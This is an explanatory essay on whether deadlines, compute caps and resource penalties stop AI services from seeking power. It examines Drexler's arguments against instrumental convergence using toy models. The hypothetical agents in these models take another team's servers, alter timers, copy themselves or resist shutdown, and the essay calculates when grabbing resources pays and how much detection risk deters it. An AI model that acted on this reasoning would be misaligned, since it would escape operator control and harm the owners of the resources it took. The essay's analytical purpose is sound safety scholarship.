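# Do time and compute limits keep AI services from seeking power?

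## What is a bounded AI service, and why might limits matter?

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Examples include a program that translates a document and one that checks the design of a bridge. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler built a model of advanced AI around such systems, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In this model, general intelligence comes from many task-focused services, including services that build new services, without requiring a single machine that can do everything.

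Drexler contrasted this model with an older picture, in which a highly capable AI is one agent pursuing one goal indefinitely. Much of the worry about AI risk came from that picture, particularly from an argument that such an agent would seek power. Power-seeking here means acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what the people who set the task meant it to use. If the argument depends on the goal being open-ended, it may not apply to systems that do bounded tasks. That depends partly on what "bounded" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

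### The instrumental convergence thesis

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps reach another goal, as people pursue money. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would come to share certain subgoals, which the paper calls drives: "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it chooses its actions for the sake of future games, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources that belong to someone else. A harmless goal can therefore give the robot reasons to act harmfully. The example assumes that there are always more games to play.

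Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the idea in its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. For a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, there are certain intermediate goals that would make success more likely, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed five, and kept the list in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will get further if it is still running tomorrow.
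- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present goals. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist talks a book-loving agent into burning books. The agent would then work against everything it now values, so it has a reason to guard against such changes.
- Cognitive enhancement. An agent set to count the grains of sand on an island would do better if it could think of a better way to count.
- Technological perfection. A software agent gains from more efficient algorithms, which let it run faster on the same hardware.
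- Resource acquisition. Even an agent that cares only about one small region of space could use matter from elsewhere to build computers for planning and defences for the region.

Bostrom attached conditions to these subgoals. His case for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one without an easy way to gather resources may find that doing so isn't worth the effort. His thesis therefore allows that some subgoals on the list won't be useful for every goal in every situation.

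An agent will not necessarily pursue a subgoal just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most people would find a bank's money useful but would not rob the bank, because they care about other things too. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the third claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal treatment, also distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of instrumental convergence, and concludes that the thesis predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

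Drexler objects a step earlier than Thorstad does, holding that more power would not even be useful for a bounded task. If the 2025 paper is right that opportunity matters, limits might also help in a simpler way, by keeping large opportunities out of a system's reach, whatever its goal.

### Services and open-ended agents

In Drexler's usage, a service is a task performed for a client, which can be a person or another program. The definition limits the result, the resources and the time. The result is a particular thing, such as a finished text or a set of design options. The resources include computation, memory and information. When the time runs out, the client has the result or goes without. The glossary of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, contrasts a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

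Drexler's standard example is machine translation. A system takes text in one language, produces text in another, and starts afresh with the next request. It needs some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well and a model of human motives to translate a novel well, so better translation could eventually require superhuman knowledge of the world. But the task would stay the same size. Drexler points out that Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and would have had none even if it had been far more intelligent. By contrast, an agent that calculates pi can always use another computer, because there is always another digit to calculate. Drexler concludes that a service would only waste effort by pursuing the subgoals on Bostrom's list.

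Translation is an easy case, however, because a system that can only turn one string of characters into another has no way to rent a server or copy itself. We can learn little from its good behaviour about systems that can do these things. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler counts self-driving cars as services, although they plan and act, along with systems that work out military tactics and strategy. Drexler is content to call many of these agents, provided that their tasks and goals are bounded. The argument therefore depends on whether a system's goals are bounded or open-ended, not on whether it acts in the world.

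### Three meanings of "bounded"

Suppose that at 9 a.m. a company asks an AI coding agent to make its checkout page load faster by 5 p.m. There are three quite different ways to limit those eight hours or the resources the agent spends in them. In each case, saying the agent "wants" something means only that it picks actions that do well by some score.

The company might give the agent a bounded objective, which is a goal under which nothing outside the task's scope or after its deadline counts. The score then depends only on the speed of the page at five o'clock. Switching the agent off a minute later would not change the score, and neither would a new server that arrives at six. A server that arrives at ten in the morning could still help, so this kind of bound removes the agent's incentive to influence what happens after five o'clock but doesn't change its incentives for the eight hours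 before then.

Alternatively, the company might impose an external limit, which is a cap on time, compute or actions that something outside the system enforces, whatever the system's goal. For example, a supervising program might kill the process at five. Suppose the agent's score adds up the speed of the page on every day from now on. The cap removes some of the agent's options but does not change how it ranks them, so it still prefers working at six to being stopped at five. Within its eight hours the agent can also do things whose effects outlast the cutoff. It could ask for an extension, leave a scheduled job running on another machine, or alter the timer. Asking for an extension is harmless and altering the timer is the sort of thing people worry about, but the agent has the same reason to do all three.

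The remaining arrangement is a resource price, which designers subtract from the agent's score for the resources it uses. Say the agent earns one point for each millisecond it takes off the loading time and loses five points for each machine-hour it uses. If the first machine-hour of testing saves 40 milliseconds, the fourth saves 6 and the fifth would save 3, the agent stops after four. Without the price, it would also use the fifth hour, and a sixth if that saved any time. The price discourages the agent from using resources for small gains, but the agent will still use a lot when the gain is large enough, and the price does not by itself make it indifferent to what happens after five. Drexler notes that designers can choose the price to shape the system, so it need not match what the computing costs.

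The bounded objective changes what the agent wants, and so does the penalty on resource use, since it alters the agent's score. The external limit changes only what the agent can do. Bostrom's 2014 book makes a related distinction, summarised in the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*, between safety methods that influence what an AI wants to do and those that restrict what it is able to do.

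Drexler relies on all three. The report's case for strong optimization as a safety measure assumes objectives bounded in space, time and scope, together with costs on resource use and on side effects, and it adds restrictions at the boundaries of each system. A critic who shows that one of these fails alone has not yet shown that the combination fails. A company that has only a timer, on the other hand, cannot borrow the conclusions that Drexler draws for systems with all three. (What the limit counts, whether seconds, steps or computation, makes a further difference.)

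### Episodes and horizons

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has two terms that make the difference between a goal that ends and a cap that stops the activity exact. An episode is the stretch of activity over which a system in training is scored. A horizon is how far ahead the system's choices take consequences into account. A short episode does not always mean a short horizon.

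Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compared two cases. In one, the time limit T is part of the task. Writing R for the reward at each step, an agent at step t then tries to maximize

G = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t−1) R(T)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than one that makes later rewards count for less. The sum stops at T. In the other case the engineers stop each episode after T steps only for convenience, to give the agent more varied experience, and the sum they want it to maximize has no last term:

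G = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of its full weight, even if no episode lasts that long.

Pardo and colleagues tried both on a small grid with a prize of 50 points in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move lost an agent one point, standing still lost it nothing, and every episode ended after three steps. The agent with the finite sum, which could see how much time remained, went for the nearest prize if it had time to reach it and otherwise stayed put. The training method for the other agent treated the cutoff as an interruption by adding an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to earn from the square it had reached. That agent learned to head for the larger prize. In a second test, a simulated hopping robot trained this way in episodes of 200 steps went on to hop for at least a million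 steps.

The same experiments revealed a drawback of bounded objectives. When the hopping robot's score ended at the time limit, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments because the fall that followed didn't lower its score. A coding agent whose objective ends at five o'clock could likewise install a fix that breaks at six. The indifference to the future that removes a reason to seize power also removes a reason to avoid causing problems after the deadline.

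### Wanting more than the limit allows

Let V(b) be the best score an agent can reach with a budget of b, and suppose someone caps the budget at B. If V has levelled off by then, because the page is already as fast as it can be, the cap makes no difference. If V is still rising at B, a slightly larger budget would bring a slightly better score, so the agent has a reason to get one. The more steeply V is rising, the stronger that reason is. Whether the agent acts on it depends on whether it can find a way and whether the gain would outweigh the drawbacks. Omohundro expected that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way, treating a barrier as one more problem to solve. The cap leaves the incentive in place, though that doesn't guarantee the system would succeed.

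Experiments with present-day agents show that a budget has little effect on behaviour when the score doesn't depend on it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models office-style tasks to complete by writing code, and told them at every turn how much of their budget remained. Before any extra training, and with no enforced cutoff, the larger model stayed within its budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) in fewer than half of its attempts. After training on task success alone, it still complied poorly and used about the same number of tokens whatever budget the researchers stated.

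Penalties for going over budget changed this. The researchers tried several schemes, including a penalty that began with the first action and a reward of either zero or minus one for any attempt that went over budget. The reward of minus one generally produced the best compliance, but the agents finished somewhat less work. Averaged over all the tests, its rate of success within budget was 6 percentage points below that of the best scheme at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the reward of zero. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the heavier penalty made the agents hesitant near the limit.

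These results support a distinction between a budget that an agent only knows about and one that affects its score. Much of the disagreement over AI services is about which kind a real system will have. The results don't show power-seeking, though, because the models were small and an agent that exceeds its token allowance may just have planned badly.

Drexler claims that useful AI work divides into tasks limited in scope, duration and resources, and that a system doing such a task gains nothing from preserving itself or acquiring more power. Critics claim that the pressure to seek power remains despite these limits, because a system can often do better within its budget by expanding the means available to it, because training applies optimization that no run-time budget restricts, and because commercial pressure loosens the limits.

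## How does Drexler argue that bounded tasks give no reason to seek power?

Drexler gives two arguments, in separate chapters of the 2019 report, that bounded tasks give an AI system no reason to seek power. The first is that if nothing after the deadline counts toward the system's goal, a subgoal that only helps later is worthless. The second is that if a system's score is reduced for using resources and causing side effects, a well-optimized system will do less that is unrelated to its task. The first argument implies that the system would be indifferent to long-term power, while the second is meant to show that it would avoid the effort of getting it.

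### The argument from goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It usually serves as a warning, because it implies that a brilliant machine could pursue something worthless or harmful. Drexler uses it for reassurance. Set out as premises, his argument runs like this:

1. Any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so it can serve a goal of limited scope and duration.
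2. Self-preservation, resource acquisition and the other subgoals on Bostrom's list help with a wide range of goals, but only with goals of indefinite scope and duration.
3. Practical tasks are limited in scope and duration, or developers can make them so.
4. A system doing such a task, however intelligent, would therefore get "no net benefit" from the longer-term subgoals on the list, and would waste resources by pursuing them.

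Suppose pursuing a subgoal uses resources worth c and brings gains worth g before the deadline and h after it. For an agent with an open-ended goal, the subgoal's "net benefit" is g + h − c. Under a bounded objective, gains after the deadline don't count, so the net benefit is g − c. For a longer-term subgoal, g is close to zero, so pursuing it is a loss of about c. If the coding agent orders a server that arrives after its five o'clock deadline, c is the time it spent ordering.

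The conclusion applies only to subgoals for which g is small and c is greater than zero. If c is zero, so that grabbing a resource has no downside, an agent with a bounded objective has no reason to prefer either grabbing it or leaving it.

Drexler argues that a highly capable system need not pursue a grand objective. The objection that it must, because rational agents maximize utility, draws on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some function. Drexler replies that these conditions are easy to meet. An agent that never does anything meets them, as does one that values all outcomes equally, or one that acts only once and so can't contradict itself. We therefore can't infer from the theorem how far into the future a system's goal reaches. Drexler adds that some useful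 systems, such as theorem provers, are hardly agents at all.

### Minsky's chess player

The premise that only indefinite goals make these subgoals useful is the weakest of the four if "indefinite" is read carelessly. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by the subgoal of turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

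A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Minsky's goal concerns a single board game, but "best possible" sets no level at which more computing stops being useful, and the goal as stated includes no date for the game and no penalty for using more machinery. If the game starts at three this afternoon, most of the conversion plan is useless because it would finish too late. Drexler's "scope" has to include the time allowed, the standard of success and the means, as well as the topic.

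Drexler's condition is also much more restrictive than Bostrom's. Bostrom's discussion, as Drexler quotes it, assumes that an agent's final goals "concern the future", while Drexler's summary limits the thesis to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A goal that ends at five this afternoon meets Bostrom's condition but not Drexler's. The same is true of any bounded task long enough for a subgoal to be worth the effort before the task ends, and the four premises don't establish what a capable system would do with such a task.

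### Are practical tasks bounded?

To argue that the tasks of AI services are bounded, Drexler lists the work of running them: asking users what they want, choosing and configuring a system, supplying it with resources, checking the quality of the results, pooling data from many runs and upgrading the system later. Each of these jobs has to be finished without undue cost or delay. He also separates providing a service from developing the system that provides it. A translation system then has no need to make itself smarter, because that is the job of a development service, whose tasks he also regards as bounded.

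Drexler finds it hard to name a bounded human goal that some other arrangement would serve more easily. That may be true, but it leaves out goals of optimizing the world, which are the ones that cause worry. A firm that wants as much profit as possible has an unbounded goal, however it divides up the work. The premise is safer as a claim about the tasks people give a system than about everything people want.

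Drexler is more cautious elsewhere in the report. He argues that a translation system could contain a great deal of knowledge about the world and still only translate. He expects the same to be true of a wide range of tasks, but says how wide is an open question.

### Race cars and buses

Drexler thinks the danger of strong optimization depends on what the system is scored on. Many people worry that the harder a system searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find some extreme way of getting one. But optimizing for a narrow task can also remove abilities the task doesn't need. A bus will never set a land speed record, and a competitive race car can't carry a load of passengers because its designers left out the seats, which would add weight and slow it down. In the same way, he argues, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, because the extra capability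 would use resources without improving the translations.

In this analogy, developers do most of the optimizing. They compare versions of a system by the quality of its results and the resources it uses, including model size, training time and running expenses. A version that uses resources on anything besides its task does worse. Under enough of this pressure, Drexler writes, the components of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He counts planning as a use of resources, so the pressure works against scheming as well as acting on a scheme.

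A system with only a bounded objective doesn't aim at remote or long-term effects, though it may still cause them by accident. If the objective also penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people, stronger optimization reduces both.

The coding agent loses five points for each machine-hour. Suppose an early version spends two machine-hours per task mapping the company's network, which does nothing for the checkout page, and so loses ten points each time. A crude training process might not distinguish a loss of that size from the ordinary variation between tasks, but a stronger one would, and would train the habit away. More optimization therefore makes this agent do less, the opposite of its effect on Minsky's chess player.

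Side effects are harder to measure than machine-hours. If the mapping crashes the payroll server, a penalty on machine-hours won't account for the crash, so somebody has to decide which effects matter and how much. Drexler proposes models that predict human approval and disapproval. Developers would train them on news, history, fiction, law and other records of how people react to events, and add cases invented to probe the models' weak points. This seems a reasonable plan, but part of the safety case then depends on how well those models predict reactions to things nobody has done before.

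The most careful statement of the argument from costs comes in the chapter on opaque systems. A system trained to serve other systems might perform tasks nobody knows about, Drexler writes, but those tasks won't be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". That allows two kinds of exception:

- An activity can be irrelevant but nearly free. A coding service built on a general language model may also be able to write fraudulent emails, and if removing that ability would save almost nothing, efficiency gives the developers no reason to remove it.
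- An activity can be costly but relevant. If the coding agent borrows another team's servers without permission and the page speeds up by more than the charge, the borrowing raises its score.

Much of the power-seeking that worries critics uses resources but helps with the task. Optimizing a service to use less time and compute removes power-seeking only where it is wasteful or where penalties make it so. Drexler does call for penalties on off-task effects, and a large enough penalty for taking someone else's servers would outweigh the benefit of using them. But then the protection comes from including the right penalty in the score.

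### When one model can do everything

Some parts of the vehicle analogy have held up better than others. A single language model can now translate a contract, write code and plan a journey, and developers often find it cheaper to reuse a broad model than to build a narrow one for each job. This weakens the claim that optimization will remove off-task capabilities. It weakens the claim about off-task activity less, because a model that planned a route while translating a contract would still be wasting computation.

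In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler describes an organization in which some AI systems generate plans, others criticize them, and others carry out the chosen plan on a schedule and a budget, with people guiding the process. One large and very capable model could fill any or all of these roles, so safety has to come from the tasks, the budgets and the checks between roles rather than from the model lacking a skill.

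In the same essay, Drexler contrasts agents, whose open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power, with "agencies", whose bounded tasks come with time and budget constraints. A commenter on LessWrong objected that people can also put time and budget constraints on a single agent. This is right, but it barely weakens Drexler's argument from goals, which applies to any system with a bounded goal, including a single agent. I think the more serious problem is that Drexler answers a worry about goals by pointing to budgets. A budget limits a system with open-ended goals only from the outside, so the system would still have a reason to plan secretly to gain power.

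In the 2019 report, Drexler also discusses external limits on AI systems. He points out that a system can't perform a task that requires information it doesn't have, and can't pass that information to another system. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Operators can also keep a system's memory separate from its work, so that it retains nothing from the tasks it does. These limits hold however intelligent the system becomes, but they require operators to know what information it lacks, which is hard with a model that has learned from a large part of the internet.

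### Logic, forecast and advice

Some steps in the argument are matters of logic and don't depend on how AI develops. If a system's score counts nothing after a deadline, then gains after the deadline are worth nothing by that score. If the orthogonality thesis is true, so that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then a superintelligent system with a bounded goal is possible. But the thesis equally implies that a superintelligent system with an unbounded goal is possible, and we can't infer from it which kind people will build.

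Other steps are forecasts that evidence could count against. These include the claims that practical tasks are already bounded, that developers will keep caring about costs under competition, and that their efforts to cut costs will remove off-task activity. The premise about tasks also includes the phrase "or can be made so", which is a claim about engineering that could be true even if no company ever bounded its tasks.

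A short chapter of the 2019 report explains that the services model both describes how people develop AI and recommends that they continue that way. Drexler considers this overlap fortunate, since developers will adopt a safety practice more readily if it fits what they already do. But he also thinks people want general, self-modifying agents badly enough that someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. The model is therefore not a prediction that bounded services will prevail by themselves, though the overlap makes it easy to misread as one.

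### What training selects for

Whether a trained system will have a bounded goal, or any lasting goal, depends on what training produces. Drexler (2025) took up that question in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he revised in January 2026 and renamed *The Resource Frame*. He starts by noting that every intelligence we have known came, directly or indirectly, from biological evolution, and suggests that this is why people expect a powerful AI to want to survive.

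Evolution selects whole organisms. An organism that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies all its other traits. In machine learning, developers and their algorithms select parameter settings that reduce a model's errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and datasets and training procedures that lead to useful behaviour. They don't select for the survival of a particular system. Drexler considers the breeding of domestic animals a closer comparison. Dairy cattle, for example, give far more milk than their wild ancestors did and need people to look after them.

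Drexler calls the usual result responsive agency. A responsive system applies its intelligence to a task when someone prompts it or gives it a role, and needn't have goals of its own between tasks. Longer memory need not change this, since many copies of a deployed system can share what each has learned, and the knowledge can persist even if no individual copy does. He similarly argues that using reinforcement learning to train a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. If that is right, training a robot to win at chess would not automatically give it the concern for future games that Omohundro assumes in his example.

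Language models complicate this argument because they learn from text by and about people. People want to go on living, and many of them pursue money and power. A model trained to predict such text learns these patterns and can reproduce them when the context prompts them. In his earlier essay on open agencies, Drexler noted that characters simulated by language models had threatened people they took for enemies and, when primed with stories of AI against humanity, had talked of world conquest. In *The Resource Frame*, he calls this way of picking up human behavior the mimicry channel. He argues that a pattern learned this way depends on context and is easier to change than a drive that the rest of an organism has formed around.

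Knowing where the behaviour comes from matters for anyone trying to fix it, but is less comforting to the people it affects. If a system copies its servers to avoid deletion, the copies exist whether it learned the habit from novels or from something deeper.

Drexler uses the term contingent agency for goal pursuit that arises from particular conditions and design choices. The sources he lists include mimicry, reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with an environment, designs that maintain a goal over time, and profit maximization by AI systems or the companies that run them. He thinks developers and governments can do something about these conditions because they are contingent. In a later overview of his essays, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he admits that the title *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* "drops important qualifiers".

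Drexler's account of selection is persuasive against the idea that AI systems will inherit an animal's will to live. It is weaker against instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Omohundro's robot, for example, needs no such instinct to resist being switched off. Drexler accepts that this reasoning is correct under certain conditions, mainly that a system acts on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. The question is then how often training and deployment will create those conditions. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is an obvious way they might arise, and it is on Drexler's own list.

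He also argues that the burden of proof lies mostly with his critics. A critic who says dangerous agency is inevitable has to show that it emerges in every sufficiently capable AI, while Drexler needs only one kind of design that stays bounded and steerable to refute this. That answers the claim of inevitability, but most of the practical worry is about whether companies will build enough dangerous systems to cause a disaster, and the existence of a safe design doesn't settle that. It also doesn't show that any particular system follows the design. And the essay's claim that survival drives don't emerge by default is about what usually happens, so it needs more than one example to support it.

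### The risks that remain

Drexler doesn't claim that a world of AI services would be safe. One of his examples of a dangerous system is driven by reinforcement learning, can read from and write to the internet, including other AI services, and has the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could profit by betting that a share price will fall and then making it fall, by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Training it in short episodes and keeping the learning algorithm separate from the trained agent don't help if the objective is to get as much money as possible by any available means.

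Drexler thinks people may well build such money-maximizers on purpose, and that these systems present particularly difficult problems. Advanced services would make building them easier, because a service that can develop any AI system on request can develop a dangerous one. He says there is no bright line between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent. Services might also combine into something that behaves like an agent without anyone intending it, and he asks for research on the conditions under which that happens.

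Other risks on his list don't require an AI system to misbehave. Criminals could use AI services to do more harm, and ordinary commercial uses could threaten jobs, privacy or military security. Companies could also build products that please people while harming them, as they already do with addictive games. By the time of *The Resource Frame*, this last risk had become Drexler's main concern. He expects developers to keep selecting systems for how well they satisfy people, and fears that this could erode human judgment and agency even if no AI tries to take control.

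A bounded service can work for a client whose goals are not bounded. Drexler writes that it would be natural for organizations or AI agents that use these services to pursue subgoals that would only hinder the services themselves. For example, a government that orders a plan might have a use for more territory, even though the planning service may have none once the plan is finished.

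## Does a deadline remove the payoff from gaining resources?

Whether a resource is worth gaining before a deadline depends on how soon its benefits exceed the effort of gaining it. Drexler's argument from goals relies on the assumption that the subgoals on Bostrom's list produce benefits too late to help with a bounded task. That is true of only some acquisitions, and simple arithmetic is enough to tell which.

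### Growing before producing

Suppose a drug company asks an AI system to test as many chemical compounds as it can in simulation before a deadline T, and nothing after T counts toward the system's score. The system starts with enough computers to test one batch an hour. It can also use those computers to do paid work and spend the money on renting more computers. Its capacity then grows at a rate r, say 10 per cent an hour. A computer can't test compounds and earn money at the same time.

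An hour of starting capacity spent on growth costs the system one batch. In return it gains the capacity to test about r more batches an hour for as long as the task lasts. Growth is therefore the better use of the computers as long as

time remaining > 1/r.

The break-even time, 1/r, is how long a newly gained resource takes to replace the resources used to obtain it. When r is 10 per cent an hour, this is ten hours. The best plan is to put everything into growth until T − 1/r, then everything into testing. If T is less than 1/r, the system should never grow.

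A system that grows for s hours and then tests until the deadline produces e^(rs) × (T − s) batches. This is greatest when s = T − 1/r, which gives a total of e^(rT − 1)/r. With r at 10 per cent an hour, the results are:

| Deadline (hours) | Hours spent growing | Final capacity (start = 1) | Batches under the best plan | Batches without growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 12 |
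| 24 | 14 | 4.1 | 41 | 24 |
| 48 | 38 | 45 | 447 | 48 |
| 100 | 90 | 8,100 | 81,000 | 100 |

With eight hours, the system behaves just as Drexler expects, because any time it spent on growth would be wasted. With twelve hours, growth raises the total by less than 2 per cent, so a small drawback or risk would outweigh the gain. With a hundred hours, the gain is enormous, and the system spends the first 90 hours expanding, even though its goal gives no value to anything after the hundredth hour. Drexler's conclusion therefore requires a duration that is short compared with the payback time, not just a bounded one.

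The payback time depends on the system as well as the task. At a growth rate of 20 per cent an hour, it falls to five hours, and the system with an eight-hour deadline would now spend three of those hours growing. At 10 per cent a year, it is ten years, far longer than any deadline in the table. A more capable system may find faster ways to earn or build, so a deadline short enough to remove the payoff for one version of a system may be too long for the next.

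Among other simplifications, the model lets capacity grow forever at the same rate, while real suppliers run out of machines. If the system can never exceed three times its starting capacity, it still completes about 39 batches with a 24-hour deadline, almost as many as without the cap, but with a 100-hour deadline its total falls from 81,000 to about 267. So a cap on capacity makes the most difference for long tasks, where a deadline does least to discourage growth.

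### Taking what already exists

Growth is slow partly because someone has to earn or build each addition. A system can sometimes skip that by taking something that already exists. Suppose the coding agent has T minutes left to work on the checkout page. It could spend c of them getting access to another team's idle servers, which would then multiply its work rate by g. (Here g is a multiplier, not the gain that the same letter stood for earlier.) If it leaves the servers alone, it does T minutes' worth of work at its original rate. If it takes them, it does (T − c)g. Taking them pays when

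(T − c)g > T.

Let T be 60 minutes and g be 2. If access takes 5 minutes, the agent gets 110 minutes' worth of work done instead of 60. If access takes 40 minutes, it gets only 40 minutes' worth done, less than if it had left the servers alone. Rearranging the inequality gives T − c > c/(g − 1), where the right-hand side is how long the agent must use the servers to make up for the time spent getting access. That takes 5 minutes in the first case and 40 in the second, when only 20 are left.

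An acquisition that takes a long time can still make up for that time quickly if it is large enough. Access that takes 40 minutes to obtain is worthwhile for any g above 3. An agent can also make several quick acquisitions in a row. If it could keep doubling its work rate every 5 minutes, ten doublings would take 50 minutes and leave ten minutes at 1,024 times its original speed, enough for 10,240 minutes' worth of work. Few companies have that many idle servers, but the example shows that taking resources can produce the same kind of growth as building them, and can recover the time spent within minutes.

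A penalty or the risk of failure can deter the agent when the deadline does not. In the 5-minute case the servers bring a net gain of 50 minutes' worth of work, so the agent would leave them alone if its score included a penalty of more than that for using them. If the agent loses only the five minutes when an attempt fails, the attempt is worthwhile when its probability of success is above about 9 per cent. If failure means that someone stops the agent and throws away its work, the probability has to be above about 55 per cent. When the acquisition is this quick, a good chance of being caught deters the agent much more than the deadline does.

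A deadline therefore removes the payoff from acquisitions with a long payback time, but not from those with a short one. This still helps a lot, because a system would probably need to build factories, buy companies or gain political influence to get lasting power over people, and these mostly take months or years. But within an hour, an agent might use a password it has found, raise its own spending limit or start copies of itself on other machines. It would have no use for any of these after the deadline, but it would also have no reason to give them back.

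### When a fixed amount is enough

In both examples more output is always better, but many tasks require only a fixed amount. Suppose the company needs only 40 minutes' worth of work from the coding agent and has given it an hour. The agent can finish on its own machine with 20 minutes to spare, and the other team's servers would add nothing to its score. The same is true of a drug company that needs 90 batches in a hundred hours. Neither system has to grow or take anything, although one that is unsure whether it has done enough may still have a use for more resources.

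This depends on how the company sets the target. If the score rewards finishing early, the servers are useful again, because they let the agent finish in 25 minutes instead of 40. If the target is 80 minutes' worth of work, the agent can't reach it in an hour on its own machine, but with the servers it would finish in 45 minutes. A fixed target that an agent can't reach by permitted means can therefore give it a stronger reason to take resources than an open-ended goal would, because it will fail without them. Someone who halves an agent's computing budget to make it safer, without lowering the target, may create this situation by accident.

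### Staying switched on

Self-preservation costs less than acquiring resources, since a system that is already running may only need to avoid being stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that it follows from even the simplest goal: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that survival would be useful to the coffee-fetching machine only for as long as the errand takes. They worry more about what they call broadly-scoped goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales or in unfamiliar situations, and which would make survival and resources useful for much longer. (They also expect training to produce such goals, which is a separate question from what a system would do if its goal really did end with the errand.)

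If a machine's task takes five minutes, being switched off can interfere with the task only during those five minutes. That leaves no time for the machine to make itself impossible to switch off, but it could still push past someone reaching for the switch. It also has less reason to resist as it completes more of the work. A system that tests one batch of compounds an hour for 100 hours has finished 90 batches after 90 hours, so an operator who stops it then prevents only the last ten.

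By contrast, a system that has spent those 90 hours growing hasn't tested anything yet, and all of its 81,000 batches depend on the last ten hours. Its reason to avoid being switched off is therefore strongest late in the task, when it also has the most resources for avoiding it. An operator would reduce both problems by requiring regular results throughout the task, since the system would have less spare capacity for growth and less to lose near the end.

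### Deadlines in a formal model of resources

The best-known attempts to prove that AI agents would seek power handle time quite differently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, uses a model with a last moment, after which nothing counts. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, and an agent assigns a value to the condition of each one. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and can save any it doesn't spend. Resources it puts into a region can produce new ones for the next step. The agent tries to maximize the total value of all the regions over all the steps, and later steps count as much as earlier ones.

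Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a way of using a region that always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes yields more. They prove that an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if a cheap lunch there lets it gain more value elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, it will still take resources from it when the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

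In this model, a finite horizon doesn't prevent an agent from taking resources, mainly because a cheap lunch by definition returns what the agent put in by the next step. In the paper's Bit Universe example, the agent can destroy a useful bit in one region to get a unit of energy, then spend that energy on making a bit useful in another. If it values the second region more, it benefits almost at once, and again at every step until the end. An earlier deadline reduces the total gain but doesn't turn it into a loss, unless the deadline comes before the exchange is complete.

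Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave humans alone has to argue that our resources would not be "worth the cost of acquiring". A deadline can provide part of that argument if the resources would take a long time to acquire and use, but it adds little if they are easy to take.

### What a discount factor near one means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used the discount factor γ instead of a final step. An agent with γ at zero cares only about the reward in the next state it reaches, while an agent with γ close to one takes the distant future almost fully into account. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible sets of rewards, of how well an agent could do from there:

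POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't influence because it is already there. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches one.

In one example, the reward in each state is a random number between zero and one. An agent in the shutdown state has to stay there, so the power of that state is 1/2, the average reward. In another state, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. Both figures are the same for every γ because the agent can use the extra option on its next move. In a third state, the agent can visit a neighbour but must then come straight back. The power of this state is 2/3 for an agent that looks one step ahead,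 and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches one and the agent looks further ahead. A short-sighted agent thus values an immediate option as much as a far-sighted one does, but cares less about whether the option lasts.

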